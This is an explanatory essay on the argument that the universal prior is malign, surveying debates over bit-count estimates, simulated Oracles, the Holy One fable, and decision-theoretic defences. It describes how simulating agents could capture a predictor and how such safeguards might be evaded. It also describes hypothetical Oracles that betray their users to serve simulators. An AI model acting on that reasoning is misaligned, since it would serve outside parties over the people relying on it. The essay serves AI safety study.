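Cohen's other argument, which doesn't depend on what the agents know, is that a short program could perhaps carry out the anthropic update directly, because the update is fairly simple. The program would take the universal prior, keep only the data that someone would use for an important decision, and sample from that data. It would have the same advantage as the agents in predicting our camera, but it would contain no agents trying to mislead us.

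Cohen estimated the cost of each route in bits. The ranges are his 50% intervals for what he would say after an hour's thought.

| Item | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Their machine hasn't output anything yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a controllable channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output the updated prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
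| **Total for the agents** | **96** | |
| **Direct program for the update** | **30** | 18–100 |

The 66-bit difference would give the direct program about 7 × 10^19 times the agents' weight. Even if A were 1,000 bits and the agents easily outweighed the true explanation, the direct program would outweigh the agents. People using the prior would then get predictions that were skewed towards important data but not deliberately falsified.

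Christiano anticipated a rival of this kind in his original post, but argued that its description would be long, because a program that samples from the universal prior has to describe that prior. In a simple programming language, even a compact interpreter for the language is usually much longer than the simplest universes one can write in it. Cohen replied that the explanation involving agents needs the same extra length. Advanced agents can only live in universes where large computations are possible, so universes where simple computations arise should be at least as common as universes where life arises.

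Christiano also thought that "important" was the wrong thing for a short program to look for. A program could instead scan many possible worlds for a distinctive feature, such as the most frequent sequence or the highest-energy experiment, and read the data it finds there. Agents who expected such programs could deliberately produce that feature. He thought data that matter to someone's decision would be much harder to specify than such features. He therefore expected every direct program to have a simpler counterpart that agents could exploit. This counterpart would remove most of the bits in the first three rows of Cohen's table. It might also remove most of the 15 bits for the decision to take part, because such features would mostly appear where agents had produced them on purpose.

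Cohen agreed that this would save a lot. He lowered his estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25, which brings the agents' total down to 81. But besides finding the agents' messages, the scanning program would have to choose between them or combine them if it found several, and it would need a way to turn a physical object into a string of bits. Cohen's "very preliminary" view was that looking for messages and looking for important data were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

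Christiano and Cohen did not reach agreement. They had narrowed the question to whether a short program can more easily find data that matter or data that agents have planted. Christiano thought the comparison was a "blow-out" in the agents' favour, and was more uncertain about whether civilisations would want to plant data at all. Cohen thought the two were close. Even an 8-bit difference would give the shorter explanation more than 99% of their combined weight, so it matters who is right, but neither had a way to measure the difference.

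### The lexical update

The length of the prior's description had already come up in a separate discussion. A program that carries out the anthropic update must specify which universal machine the reasoner's prior is based on. In another post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, interstice called the agents' advantage on this point the "lexical update."

Suppose we use a prior based on a machine U′. Agents who find that their universe has a short description on U′ have evidence that anyone taking them seriously is probably using U′, so they can concentrate on those reasoners straight away. A direct program can't use this evidence, so it has to contain a description of U′.

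The original version of interstice's post argued that this advantage cancels out. The agents are supposed to want influence over universes that are simple on some other machine, U. But if they live in a universe that is simple on U′, they might care about universes that are simple on U′ instead. Agents who cared about U would then be rarer by as many bits as it takes to describe U on U′, which would cancel the advantage.

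Christiano replied that he still tentatively thought the update worked. He argued that if the agents care about what is simple on U′, they will look for reasoners in universes that are simple on U′, and ours is one of them. The true explanation also has to specify our universe, and the length of that specification is measured on U′ too. He couldn't see how U would matter.

After this, interstice withdrew the objection and restated the result more exactly. Suppose there is a short program Q that takes two machines, X and Y. It finds every place where someone uses Y as the basis for a universal prior, and weights each place by its effect on worlds that are simple on X. Write K′ for description length on U′. Then the two costs are:

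- Direct program: K′(U) + K′(U′) + K′(us, given Q(U, U′))
- Agents: K′(U) + K′(us, given Q(U, U′))

The agents save K′(U′), the length of the machine's description of itself. This comparison measures only that advantage, because it leaves out the length added by Q and by getting agents and a channel. It also assumes that the agents and the direct program use the same criterion for what is important.

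Cohen's 30 bits for the direct program therefore have to cover both a definition of importance and a self-description of the machine. He was willing to assume that the agents knew the right prior without using any extra bits, and thought that a direct program could be built on the right prior too. But 30 bits is less than four typed characters, which looks very small for both an interpreter and a definition. If they actually took more than 96 bits, the agents would come out ahead in his own table.

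### Wei Dai's accounting

Wei Dai proposed a version in which the agents don't need a simpler universe or a special channel. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes his argument, which uses two deterministic universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. They have the same laws of physics, P, but different initial conditions. Predictoria contains a planet whose inhabitants use the universal prior. Adversaria contains a civilisation that has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of that planet.

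To make the costs easy to compare, he supposes that each simulation is a full-scale physical reconstruction of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The descriptions are:

- Real planet: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start, given P) + K(location of the planet)
- Simulated planet: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start, given P) + K(location of the simulation)

The laws take the same length to describe in both cases. If the two starting conditions are about equally simple and the two locations about equally easy to specify, each simulated planet gets roughly the same prior weight as the real one. The simulators and their nanobots don't make the description longer, for the same reason that the agents' decision to deviate added no code.

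This avoids most of Cohen's objections. A rule that reads a camera on a real planet will read one on a physical reconstruction just as well, so the simulators only need to build the planet accurately and wait. They don't need to know anything about an output tape.

Wei Dai concluded that the simulations together vastly outweigh the original. A trillion simulations would have an advantage of about 40 bits, since a trillion is about 2^40. This conclusion is right if the program locates a planet by its address in space and time. If the program instead uses a description and an index number, the rule for copies applies and the advantage disappears.

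The simulators also have to decide which planets to simulate. If there are 2^60 equally plausible planets like ours and they spread a trillion simulations evenly among them, they will run about one simulation for every million planets, which turns the 40-bit advantage into a 20-bit disadvantage. They can reduce this disadvantage by simulating only planets where someone is about to make an important decision, which is the anthropic update again.

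Wei Dai's argument also assumes that civilisations like the one in Adversaria are not much rarer than civilisations like ours. He thought a civilisation at our stage was fairly likely to go on to run such simulations, and that those that did would run enough of them to more than make up for those that didn't.

He also explained how the simulators could keep their share as time passes. Once they have interfered with a simulation and seen what happens, they can shut it down and use the computer to run a copy of one they haven't touched, so the number of untouched copies would stay the same. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* replies that a complete explanation also has to specify when the simulators interfere. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the moments when we would seriously expect interference become rarer, and the inhabitants of Predictoria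 should eventually learn that they are not in that kind of simulation. This could take a very long time, though, and they might make many important decisions first.

Cole Wyeth, who wrote that reply, thought the comparison depends on whether describing Adversaria's laws takes more bits than picking out our planet within our own universe. If Adversaria is full of intelligent life, its laws may allow a short description of "a planet with intelligent life", which provides most of the information needed to find us. He couldn't tell which description was longer, but thought the difference couldn't be large.

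### The missing figures

Nobody has a measured value, or even a well-supported estimate, for any of these quantities:

| Quantity | A higher value favours |
|---|---|
| Bits saved by ignoring data that no important decision depends on | The agents |
| Bits needed for the simplest channel that agents can control | The true explanation |
| Errors in the agents' guesses about which data reasoners will have | The true explanation |
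| Length of a program that finds important data without agents | The agents |
| Length of the machine's description of itself | The agents |
| Simulated copies of each real planet, if the program uses addresses | The agents |

Some parts of this comparison look easier to study than others. People could at least look for short interpreters for a programming language written in that same language, which would put an upper limit on the length of the machine's self-description. They could also search small cellular automata for channels that structures inside the automaton can control. Estimating the agents' errors would require a theory of which civilisations use which priors, and for what.

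All of these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls that choice a big open question in algorithmic information theory, to which "no answer is in sight". An interpreter between two ordinary languages could easily take more than the 66 bits that separate Cohen's totals, so he and Christiano could both be right about different machines. Choosing a machine at random wouldn't settle the matter in our favour, because agents can concentrate on the machines that suit them. If there are enough civilisations, any machine we picked might suit one of them.

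## Whether a belief in being simulated is an error

The missing bit counts would show how much weight a reasoner with the universal prior gives to the hypothesis that its observations come from agents simulating its world, but not whether a high weight is a mistake. If other agents run most of the copies of an AI, and a copy cannot tell which one it is, it may be right to conclude that it is probably one that they run.

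### The Oracle and the alien treaty

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the universal prior does little of the work in Christiano's argument. In his story, humanity must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. It consults an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that always tries to predict honestly. The question is how likely the President is to approve of the decision ten years later, first if humanity fights and then if it gives in. By any ordinary calculation, the humans would win and the demands are unjust, so war should get the higher figure. The Oracle favours surrender, for these reasons:

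1. A simulation containing only the Oracle and its observations is cheap to run.
2. Other civilisations could run millions of these for every real decision of this importance, so the Oracle is probably in one.
3. A natural motive for running them is to influence real Oracles that reason in this way.
4. The Oracle can estimate what the simulators want. It works out that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are.
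5. The simulators will therefore show it an approving President if it recommends surrender, and a disapproving one if it recommends war.

This argument does not use description length. Matolcsi considers it "basically irrelevant" whether civilisations can arise in very simple universes or control simple output channels, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and just run more simulations.

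To recommend surrender, the Oracle must believe both that it is in a simulation and that the simulators are likely enough to intervene to favor surrender. Suppose, for illustration, that without interference from simulators the President would approve of a war with a probability of 90% and of a surrender with a probability of 30%. Let p be the probability that simulators will reward surrender and punish war. The Oracle then predicts approval with a probability of 0.9(1 − p) for war and 0.3(1 − p) + p for surrender, so surrender has the higher predicted approval only if p is above 37.5%. An Oracle that is 99% sure it is in a simulation, but thinks that only a third of simulations have this purpose and that simulators don't interfere in the rest, still recommends war, because p is only 33%.

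A commenter attacked the fourth premise, arguing that the hypothesis that we live in a simulation fits any observation, so we learn nothing from believing it about what the simulators value. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence with plenty of computing power, perhaps running simulations of its own, would learn at least something about the distribution of their values, and that this would be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how sure the Oracle is that simulators of one kind or the other will decide what it sees. If it is 99.9% sure, it recommends surrender even if only 51% of them favour the aliens. If it is 90% sure, the share has to be above 53%.

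Matolcsi also thinks all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out the distribution of their values and serves it. This shared wish is a reason to doubt that their influence would cancel out completely. He considered the basic argument that we are probably in a simulation pretty strong, but he called the third and fourth premises speculative and had low confidence in them.

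The story also doesn't give the second premise enough support. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated Oracles and infinitely many real ones, so "most" has no meaning until we choose a measure, a rule for weighting them. Matolcsi accepts this and treats the universal prior as one such measure, though he finds it very odd to weight moments by how easy they are to describe. Under that measure, the simulators might need only one simulation in an easily described place.

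Under the rule for copies, running more simulations helps only if a program finds each one by its address. So we can drop the universal prior and keep Matolcsi's conclusion only if we use another measure under which the number of simulations matters. His version is easier to follow partly because it leaves the choice of measure open.

### Which copies the prediction is for

One commenter thought that the Oracle makes an elementary error when it concludes that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that most beings in the Oracle's position are in simulations and that the Oracle is only reporting what it expects to observe. Another commenter called the Oracle defective, because it predicts well in simulated worlds and terribly in the world where its users are real.

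They seem to be scoring different things. Suppose there is one real Oracle and a million simulated copies, and that the outcome is certain in each case. If every Oracle predicts what simulators would arrange, all the simulated copies are right and the real one is wrong. If they all use ordinary reasoning instead, only the real one is right. The first policy is therefore almost perfect across all the Oracles, but the people who consult the real one see only its failure.

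So the Oracle's belief can be a correct estimate of where a typical copy is and still make its answer useless to the people who asked. Whether this is an error depends on which copies the prediction was meant to be accurate for, and the people in the story never told the Oracle which ones.

In the story, the Oracle also disagrees with a poor farmer whose planet goes to the aliens. The farmer protests that nobody who only wanted to influence Oracles would simulate his life in such detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. The farmer's own experience is excellent evidence against that kind of simulation, but the Oracle doesn't have that experience.

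### The Holy One and the milkmaid

Vanessa Kosoy put this dependence on the reasoner's point of view at the centre of a review of Mark Xu's post. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls the prior's notion of simplicity "unintuitive", because it counts only the length of a program and ignores how long the program runs. Kosoy denied that this kind of distortion causes the problem. In the review, the attack threatens any AI with three features:

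- It prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses are Cartesian, meaning that they are about its own stream of actions and observations.
- It reasons well enough to do what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations are like.

Kosoy illustrated this with a fable. You wake up without memories in a chalk circle, and seven wizards tell you that they have summoned you, the Holy One, to save their world. You soon understand its physics, and the idea that someone is simulating it doesn't explain any of its laws particularly well. But you still wonder why you experience the world as the Holy One rather than as a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Metacosmology offers the explanation that many simple universes contain civilisations with a motive to simulate this world from the Holy One's point of view, so that the Holy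 One will conclude that it is being simulated. You reach that conclusion and start working for those civilisations.

The simulation hypothesis gets more weight here because of the bridge rule, the part of a Cartesian hypothesis that connects a described world to the reasoner's own observations. A hypothesis without simulators needs bits to single out the Holy One, while in the simulation hypothesis the simulators have already done most of that work.

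A commenter asked whether Kosoy would also come to believe the attackers' story after enough time spent on metacosmology and, if not, why an intelligent AI would. Kosoy answered that the Holy One and a milkmaid should not expect to agree. History depends on what the Holy One does, so attackers have a reason to simulate that point of view, but they have little reason to target a milkmaid. If she did come to suspect a simulation, it might be of a different kind and have a different purpose.

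Some invented figures show how both can be reasoning correctly. Suppose the true explanation is equally long for each of them. Specifying the attackers' universe and output channel adds 40 bits to the simulation hypothesis, but the attackers shorten the Holy One's version by 60 bits by ignoring unimportant people. That version is then 20 bits shorter than the truth, so the odds are about a million to one in its favour. If the attackers give the milkmaid 2^−30 of the weight they give the Holy One, her version is 30 bits longer than the Holy One's. That makes it 10 bits longer than the truth, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 against it. The two could tell each other everything they know about the world and still disagree, because each is explaining a different stream of observations.

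Matolcsi's probabilities vary in this way within a single day. He suspects simulators are more interested in how people in young civilisations think about simulations than in how they relax. So while writing about the subject, he believed he was probably in a small simulation containing little besides himself, but on a beach he would put the probability below 50%.

Designers who find the simulation hypothesis absurd therefore can't conclude that their AI is wrong to accept it. Their position is closer to the milkmaid's, while the AI may be in the Holy One's. Kosoy suspected but had not proved that reasoners would reach the same beliefs if they used physicalist hypotheses, which describe the world from outside.

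Agreement might not be enough, though. Matolcsi considers an Oracle that assumes the humans exist just as much as it does. Simulating everyone on Earth during the few centuries before a civilisation spreads into space would still take few resources compared with influencing the future of a whole universe. The Oracle and the humans could then agree that they were all probably in a simulation, and the Oracle's predictions would still serve the simulators.

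The commenter who had questioned Kosoy also found it hard to imagine giving any argument of this kind more than 95% confidence, because some doubt would always remain about whether this way of thinking was sensible. Kosoy said this was because nobody yet knows metacosmology, and asked the commenter to imagine that it explained the precise values of physical constants that no other theory could explain. A success like that would weaken this doubt, but until there is one, a cautious reasoner has good grounds for it.

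Kosoy presented the review as an informal picture and left the mathematics for later. It makes a good case that the argument can begin without the universal prior, but it doesn't show that the attackers' explanation would still be shorter than the true one under some other notion of simplicity.

### Robots and dust clouds

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on the theory of AIXI, wrote in April 2025 that conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, had partly changed his view that the universal prior was reasoning properly. He now thinks the prior makes the specific mistake of not expecting to be running on a computer inside the world it models.

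Under the prior, a stream of data could come from anywhere. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* contrasts sensors on a robot with the inside of a star and with a random cloud of dust, an example Wyeth attributes to Kosoy. Very few such places contain something that reasons. The true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot, and the anthropic update lets the attackers avoid most of those bits. Observations soon rule out the dust clouds, but they don't remove the attackers' advantage, because a simulated robot fits the observations exactly as well as a real one.

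A person in the same position wouldn't be surprised that the data come from something that reasons. We know that anything drawing conclusions about our universe is part of it, so a reasoner could exclude dust clouds as the source of the data before looking at any. It would exclude them under both hypotheses, and this part of the attackers' advantage would disappear. To that extent, the universal prior's belief in simulators is an error, because it results from ignoring something the reasoner can know.

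Even with this correction, attackers would save bits by ignoring reasoners whose decisions don't matter to them. Matolcsi's argument also still holds. Every copy in his story is a reasoner, so an Oracle that fully expected to be running on a computer would still have to work out whose computer it was.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state precisely how AIXI fails as a model of an agent that is part of its own world, and to prove that these failures occur. The argument for the attack has no comparable proof, and Wyeth concluded only that it isn't obviously flawed.

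Wyeth compared the belief in being simulated to an argument for intelligent design. In that argument, a thinker finds it unlikely that he should be a conscious being when he could have been a rock. He infers that a conscious being created the universe and takes an interest in him, so he tries to find out what this being wants in case it punishes him. Wyeth had expected the universal prior to reject such reasoning as needlessly complicated. He came to think that it would give the argument more weight than we might, because being inside a robot is improbable under that prior.

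### What an attacker would still need

Wyeth remained doubtful that an attack would succeed. He listed six demands on the attackers and their universe:

- The universe has to be computationally simple.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program specified intelligence directly, it would be shorter to use that specification to find the real reasoner.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because the program must also specify when to look.
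- The inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes. Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake.
- They need a large amount of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other attackers. This could be difficult, because nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior, so the attackers may struggle to reason about one another.

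The universe under attack must also be computable, and preferably simple, or the attackers will need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must be able to reason about the attackers, though they can probably do so only approximately.

A long list of demands on the attackers doesn't by itself make the attack negligible, because under the prior each demand matters only for the number of bits it adds. If half of all civilisations met each of the six demands, independently of the others, one in 64 would meet them all, and the list would add only 6 bits. A single demand that only one civilisation in a million could meet would add about 20. The list therefore makes the attack negligible only if at least one demand is close to impossible to meet. The best candidate may be the fourth, since it depends on an argument about values that Wyeth left for another occasion.

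For the attack to work, the inhabitants must also be able to reason about the attackers. If they can't estimate what the attackers would do, the attackers gain nothing from having a large weight in the prior.

Matolcsi's version doesn't have the first requirement, because his simulators can live in a universe as complicated as ours. They still need a motive, computing power and an Oracle that can predict them.

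Wyeth thought that even if all eight conditions held, the attackers' hypothesis would start without a drastic advantage over the alternatives and would lose probability over time. He guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Any robot we built would have to use an approximation of the prior, and he didn't know whether the argument would apply to the approximation. He was also unsure whether the question mattered outside academic research.

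### If the belief is correct and the result unwanted

One participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that the same simulation could be a fair offer or a fraud, depending on the reasoner's prior. If the prior weights universes correctly, simulators who reward obedience are offering the reasoner a trade worth accepting. But if it overweights the simulators' universe by even a few bits, they can persuade the reasoner to give up its entire universe for a small share of theirs. Wyeth thought experience would correct a bad prior, because the reasoner would learn from the first promised reward that failed to appear. The participant answered that the reasoner might have handed over its power by then.

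It isn't clear that any one weighting is correct. Matolcsi found it plausible that there is an objective fact about how real each world is, which we might be able to discover. A commenter on his post thought that we choose a prior much as we choose our ethics, guided by mathematical facts that make some choices more natural than others. On that view, a designer who dislikes what an AI concludes about simulators can give the AI a different prior without making it less truthful.

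If Matolcsi is right, the designer has a harder problem, because making the AI more accurate doesn't help. The Oracle recommends surrender because it is honest and intelligent. A less intelligent predictor that had never thought about simulations would have recommended war.

The AI can't be expected to notice the attack either. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post pointed out that, to a reasoner, malign hypotheses are "just beliefs about the way the world is" and don't feel foreign.

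Designers might have the AI stop and consult them whenever its hypotheses recommend different actions. Kosoy objected that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything. If it ignored improbable hypotheses to avoid this, it might ignore the true one. In the example of the Holy One, the simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, which therefore has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that ignored every hypothesis with a probability below one in 100,000 would ignore the true one and find no conflict.

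None of this implies that current training methods would produce such an Oracle. A commenter argued that training rewards useful behaviour, and that devotion to a hypothetical simulator is a poor way to earn those rewards. Matolcsi agreed, and said that probably none of it matters in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

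He thought the largest mistake in the story was that the humans asked for the probability that the President would approve, when they cared about making a good decision. Their decision has much larger effects if nobody is simulating them, so an AI could keep its belief in simulators and still base its actions on the case where there are none.

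## Acting as if one is not in a simulation

An AI can believe that it is probably in a simulation without doing what the simulators want. This matters because an attacker may be able to make the belief true. A comment on Arbital points out that if a safeguard removes only false beliefs about simulations, an attacker can get past it by actually running the simulations. A safeguard that changes how the AI chooses doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the belief being false.

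### Weighing the stakes

Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it is in a simulation. It has to choose between obeying the simulators and doing what would be best if there were none. The simulation is small, so disobeying would cost the AI only one unit of whatever it values. If nobody is simulating it, the same decision affects a million units, because the AI could go on to influence a large part of the universe. The expected gains are:

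- Obeying: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 units
- Acting for the unsimulated case: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units

The AI should therefore act as if it were not in a simulation, even though it thinks it almost certainly is. Obeying becomes the better choice only when the odds of being in a simulation exceed a million to one, which means the simulation hypothesis must be almost 20 bits shorter to describe than the truth. The Holy One faced a gap of exactly 20 bits, or odds of 1,048,576 to 1, which would be just enough to favor obeying.

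Matolcsi, who thinks the Oracle should have weighed expected values instead of probabilities, applies the same argument to himself. While writing about simulations, he thought there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky before the simulators shut him down. He would still have refused a friend's offer of a $100 bet on it, because he would win only if he was about to stop existing and couldn't spend the money. The winnings would be useless to him even if the probability were 60%, say, and an even bet gained $20 on average.

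A commenter suggested building this into the Oracle's goal by having it aim to give accurate answers to its makers in the unsimulated universe. It would then be indifferent to how well it did in simulations, and would recommend war. But "its makers in the unsimulated universe" is another pointer that the Oracle would have to resolve correctly.

The factor of a million depends on what the AI values. An AI that only wants a high number on its own wire gains as much from a simulated high number as from a real one, so the factor is 1 and its decision depends on the 99%. The same may be true of an AI with a small task, such as Yudkowsky's example of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. Two simulated strawberries would complete the task as well as real ones, unless the designers have somehow specified that only unsimulated strawberries count. Matolcsi also has no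 good answer for people who care only about themselves, and suspects that such selfishness is not a coherent goal.

He also accepts that some simulations may be very large, and that simulators could offer rewards in their own universe. He thinks a large enough reward would be a fair deal and should influence the AI. As a first approximation, he still treats decisions made outside simulations as much more important, because unsimulated worlds are much bigger in total than simulated ones.

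Another commenter objected that calculating expected values also requires a prior over worlds. Matolcsi replied that simulators can't manipulate expected values in the same way, since an agent doesn't care much about being recreated in a tiny simulation. That seems right about small simulations, but an AI whose prior overweights the simulators' universe could still give up its own universe for a small share of theirs.

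### Choosing one policy for all the copies

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, leads to the same conclusion without requiring the agent to know which copy it is. It compares policies, which are rules that specify an action for every observation the agent might make. It evaluates each policy by adding up the results everywhere a copy of the agent follows it, before taking the agent's actual observations into account.

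Suppose there are 99 simulated copies of the AI and one unsimulated original. A policy of obeying gains one unit for each simulated copy, or 99 in total. A policy of acting for the unsimulated case gains a million units through the original. The second gain is about 10,100 times the first, the same ratio as in the calculation with probabilities, because the number of copies replaces probability as the weight on each case.

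Kosoy accepted this reasoning for an agent that knows its values, and pointed out that it doesn't require the full theory. The reasoning works as long as the agent's choices make much less difference to what it values under the simulation hypotheses than under ordinary ones.

With two million simulated copies, obeying gains two million units in total and becomes the better policy. But the simulators would then have to provide two million units of something the AI values to gain control of one million. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, running simulations that use few resources doesn't help the simulators, because those simulations also contain little that the AI values. Threats could be more effective than rewards, since creating suffering may take far fewer resources than the AI would give up to prevent it.

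In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth argued that a causal decision theorist is also fairly safe. Such an agent considers only what its own choice will cause, so it will act for the universe it believes it is in and won't trade with others. Another participant called this "an enormous misconception". Others can still influence a causal decision theorist, even though it doesn't try to influence them acausally. Suppose it can prove that a civilisation will run trillions of simulations of it and reward obedience in all of them, and it concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in these simulations. Causal decision theory then recommends obeying if the reward is worth more than 1/999 of what the agent would lose by obeying outside the simulations.

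Wyeth replied that believing one may be in a simulation is not the same as making an acausal trade. He added that threats may stay credible longer than promised rewards, because an agent that always gives in never finds out whether the simulators would have carried them out.

### Refusing to respond

So far the AI has taken the number of simulations as given. Its own policy may affect that number, because simulators who want to influence it have no reason to run simulations if it won't respond. One commenter on Wyeth's post thought this made the malign prior mainly a problem for decision theory, because the simulators will try to get into an agent's prior only if the agent would then do what they want.

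The participant also put this in symbols. Let O be the AI's observations, q the real world, and s a world in which simulators reproduce O in order to influence the AI. The prior is malign for this AI if p(s | O) is greater than p(q | O). Now let R be the supposition that the AI's reasoning never takes the simulators into account. The claim is:

p(s | O, R) = 0 < p(q | O, R)

R is a logical counterfactual. We suppose that a reasoning procedure gives a certain output, then follow the consequences wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. If the simulators predict that the AI will refuse, they don't run the simulation. The AI can then be correctly confident that it is in the real world.

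The zero is too strong because it depends on the simulators predicting this particular AI and acting on the prediction. Suppose instead that they target a large class of AIs without knowing which will comply, and that each simulation uses a trillionth of the resources an obedient AI could give them. They gain more than they use if more than one AI in a trillion obeys. If only one in a billion obeys, they gain a thousand times what they use. Refusal by one AI, or even by almost every AI in the class, therefore hardly affects their decision.

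Simulators who could predict each AI individually would not simulate the ones that refuse. But simulating an AI may be the easiest way to find out whether it refuses, in which case the refuser's copies exist anyway. Refusing still denies the simulators control of the unsimulated AI, but it no longer gives the AI reason to think it is unsimulated, and the simulated copies may suffer for it. Whether the policy is worthwhile again depends on the stakes, because refusing loses little if the simulators can only withhold small rewards but could be very harmful if they carry out large threats.

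Simulators can't gain more control over the original, unsimulated AI by announcing themselves. A voice from the sky would tell a simulated AI that it was in a simulation, but the original would never hear it. The AI could adopt a policy of obeying only after hearing such a voice, and the original would act as it did before. Simulators who want to control the original therefore have to stay silent until it has decided, and rely on it to work out what they want.

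In a separate forum discussion of the universal prior, one participant argued that potential attackers also have a reason to hold back. They too are trying to work out which world they are in, and could be victims of the same kind of attack. If all these agents reason alike, those who decide to attack others are in effect deciding that others will attack them. They would all do better if nobody attacked, and everyone could then trust the prior as it stands.

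The other participant in that discussion also found it plausible that nobody attacks, but because nobody relies on the prior without protection. Xu had considered this explanation and noted that it fails if some civilisations are naive. The calculation about rare compliance suggests that even a few naive civilisations could make attacks worthwhile. An attacker that is confident of its own location, or that wouldn't respond to an attack itself, also has little to fear from a world in which attacks are common.

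### When the AI doesn't know its values

Both the argument from stakes and the updateless calculation start from a fixed set of values. In an exchange with Christiano, Kosoy objected that an AI still learning what to value has no such set. The attack targets whatever process the AI uses to discover its values, as in her example of the false human with the values of the superintelligence Mu.

Suppose the AI assigns a 1% probability to watching a real human and 99% to watching Mu's impostor. If it infers its values before deciding how to act, it adopts Mu's values before it considers the argument from stakes. It then correctly concludes that, by those values, nearly everything important lies outside the simulation, so it acts as if it were outside, which is what Mu wanted.

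An updateless AI could avoid settling on one set of values at the start and treat them as an unknown fact. This doesn't help if the unsimulated AI controls a million units under either hypothesis:

- Serving the human: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Serving Mu: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

The million appears on both sides and cancels, so the result depends on the 99-to-1 odds. This calculation puts human values and Mu's on a common scale, which is a problem in itself. The AI can use the argument from stakes to work out where its actions matter most, but not whose values it should serve there.

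Christiano agreed with Kosoy about this. He thought that, for now, the problem would probably defeat any attempt to analyse an AI formally. He also thought that something like the universal prior was part of every credible proposal for recovering a utility function. He thought they might disagree about how severe the problem was, or how likely it was to disappear with better understanding of the subject.

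In a later discussion, he explained that a decision theory could protect an agent with a fixed utility function, because such an agent uses induction only to find out how its actions affect what it values. Malign hypotheses may then dominate its predictions about its own experiences without dominating its decisions. But an AI "seems again vulnerable to attack" if its designers define its utility function by applying induction to its experiences, for example by having it learn from a human.

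One reader of the original exchange doubted that this was a problem, reasoning that Mu can interfere only with learning inside its own simulations. An AI could therefore ignore simulation hypotheses while it learns its values. Its simulated copies would learn Mu's values, but the unsimulated AI, which is the one that matters, would learn the human's. On this view, Mu has no influence over an AI that doesn't deliberately allow it.

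The answer was that nobody knows how to specify what the AI should ignore. The reader had overlooked that the proposal needs a formal definition, and accepted the answer.

A definition is difficult to write. A rule against hypotheses in which a computer runs the AI's world would miss Wei Dai's simulators, who build a physical copy of a planet. Ruling out hypotheses in which intelligent agents arrange what the AI observes would exclude the truth, because Maria typed the messages and engineers built the keyboard. People can tell Maria from Mu in a story, but the AI's hypotheses are programs that don't label one agent as the user and another as the attacker. Kosoy later proposed examining which agents each hypothesis contains.

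The definition also has to catch nearly all malign hypotheses. Suppose these together have a billion times the weight of the true hypothesis, an advantage of about 30 bits. A filter that removes 99.9% of their weight still leaves them with a million times the weight of the true one. If the attackers' advantage were only 100 to 1, the same filter would leave them with a tenth of its weight. So whether this defence works also depends on the missing bit counts.

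### Whether a decision theory can help a manipulated model

The proposal to refuse led to a longer dispute under Wyeth's post in 2025. A second participant argued that no decision theory could solve the problem, because every decision theory needs a model of the situation to choose an action. That model comes from a prior, which may be malign. An agent can't decide to act independently of its beliefs on the grounds that they are malign, since that judgment is itself a belief.

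The first participant replied that the model also contains a rough model of the agent itself, which affects the worlds the agent is likely to find itself in. The participant gave the example of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor called Omega offers someone two boxes, having put a large sum in one only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. An agent that takes one box, and accounts for the link between its reasoning and Omega's prediction, will think it very unlikely that Omega predicted it would take both. Similarly, an agent that refuses to respond to simulators should think it unlikely that they are simulating it.

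The second participant couldn't see which fact in the model the counterfactual was meant to change. The first admitted that nobody had formalised logical counterfactuals and didn't expect to do so in a forum comment.

They were partly talking about different agents. The first had in mind an AI that considers an explicit story, such as a demon that will impose an enormous penalty unless the AI obeys. The second suggested dropping the story and imagining that the AI's model, which it can't look inside, suddenly predicts a loss of 10^10 for most of the available actions. In the first case, the AI can consider why the demon would make the threat and whether the demon would still make it if the AI always refused. In the second, the AI has only a list of actions and predicted losses, so it has nothing to apply the policy to.

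A refusal policy therefore works only if the AI can see why its model makes the predictions it does and can recognise a simulator's motive in those reasons. But the reasons come from the same model. If malign hypotheses also control the model's conclusions about how simulators would respond to a refusal, the AI may wrongly conclude that refusing is futile. The second participant's objection is strongest here, and formalising logical counterfactuals would not remove it. The first participant's point still applies to an AI that reasons soundly about simulators and is only uncertain whether it is in one of their simulations.

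### Anthropic capture as a method of control

Bostrom had earlier considered the same belief as a way of controlling an AI. An EA Forum entry that refers to his book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes anthropic capture as a method of capability control, in which an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Hubinger and colleagues later used the same term for a failure in which malign simulators capture a predictor. Both uses rely on an AI that adjusts its behaviour to please simulators who may not exist.

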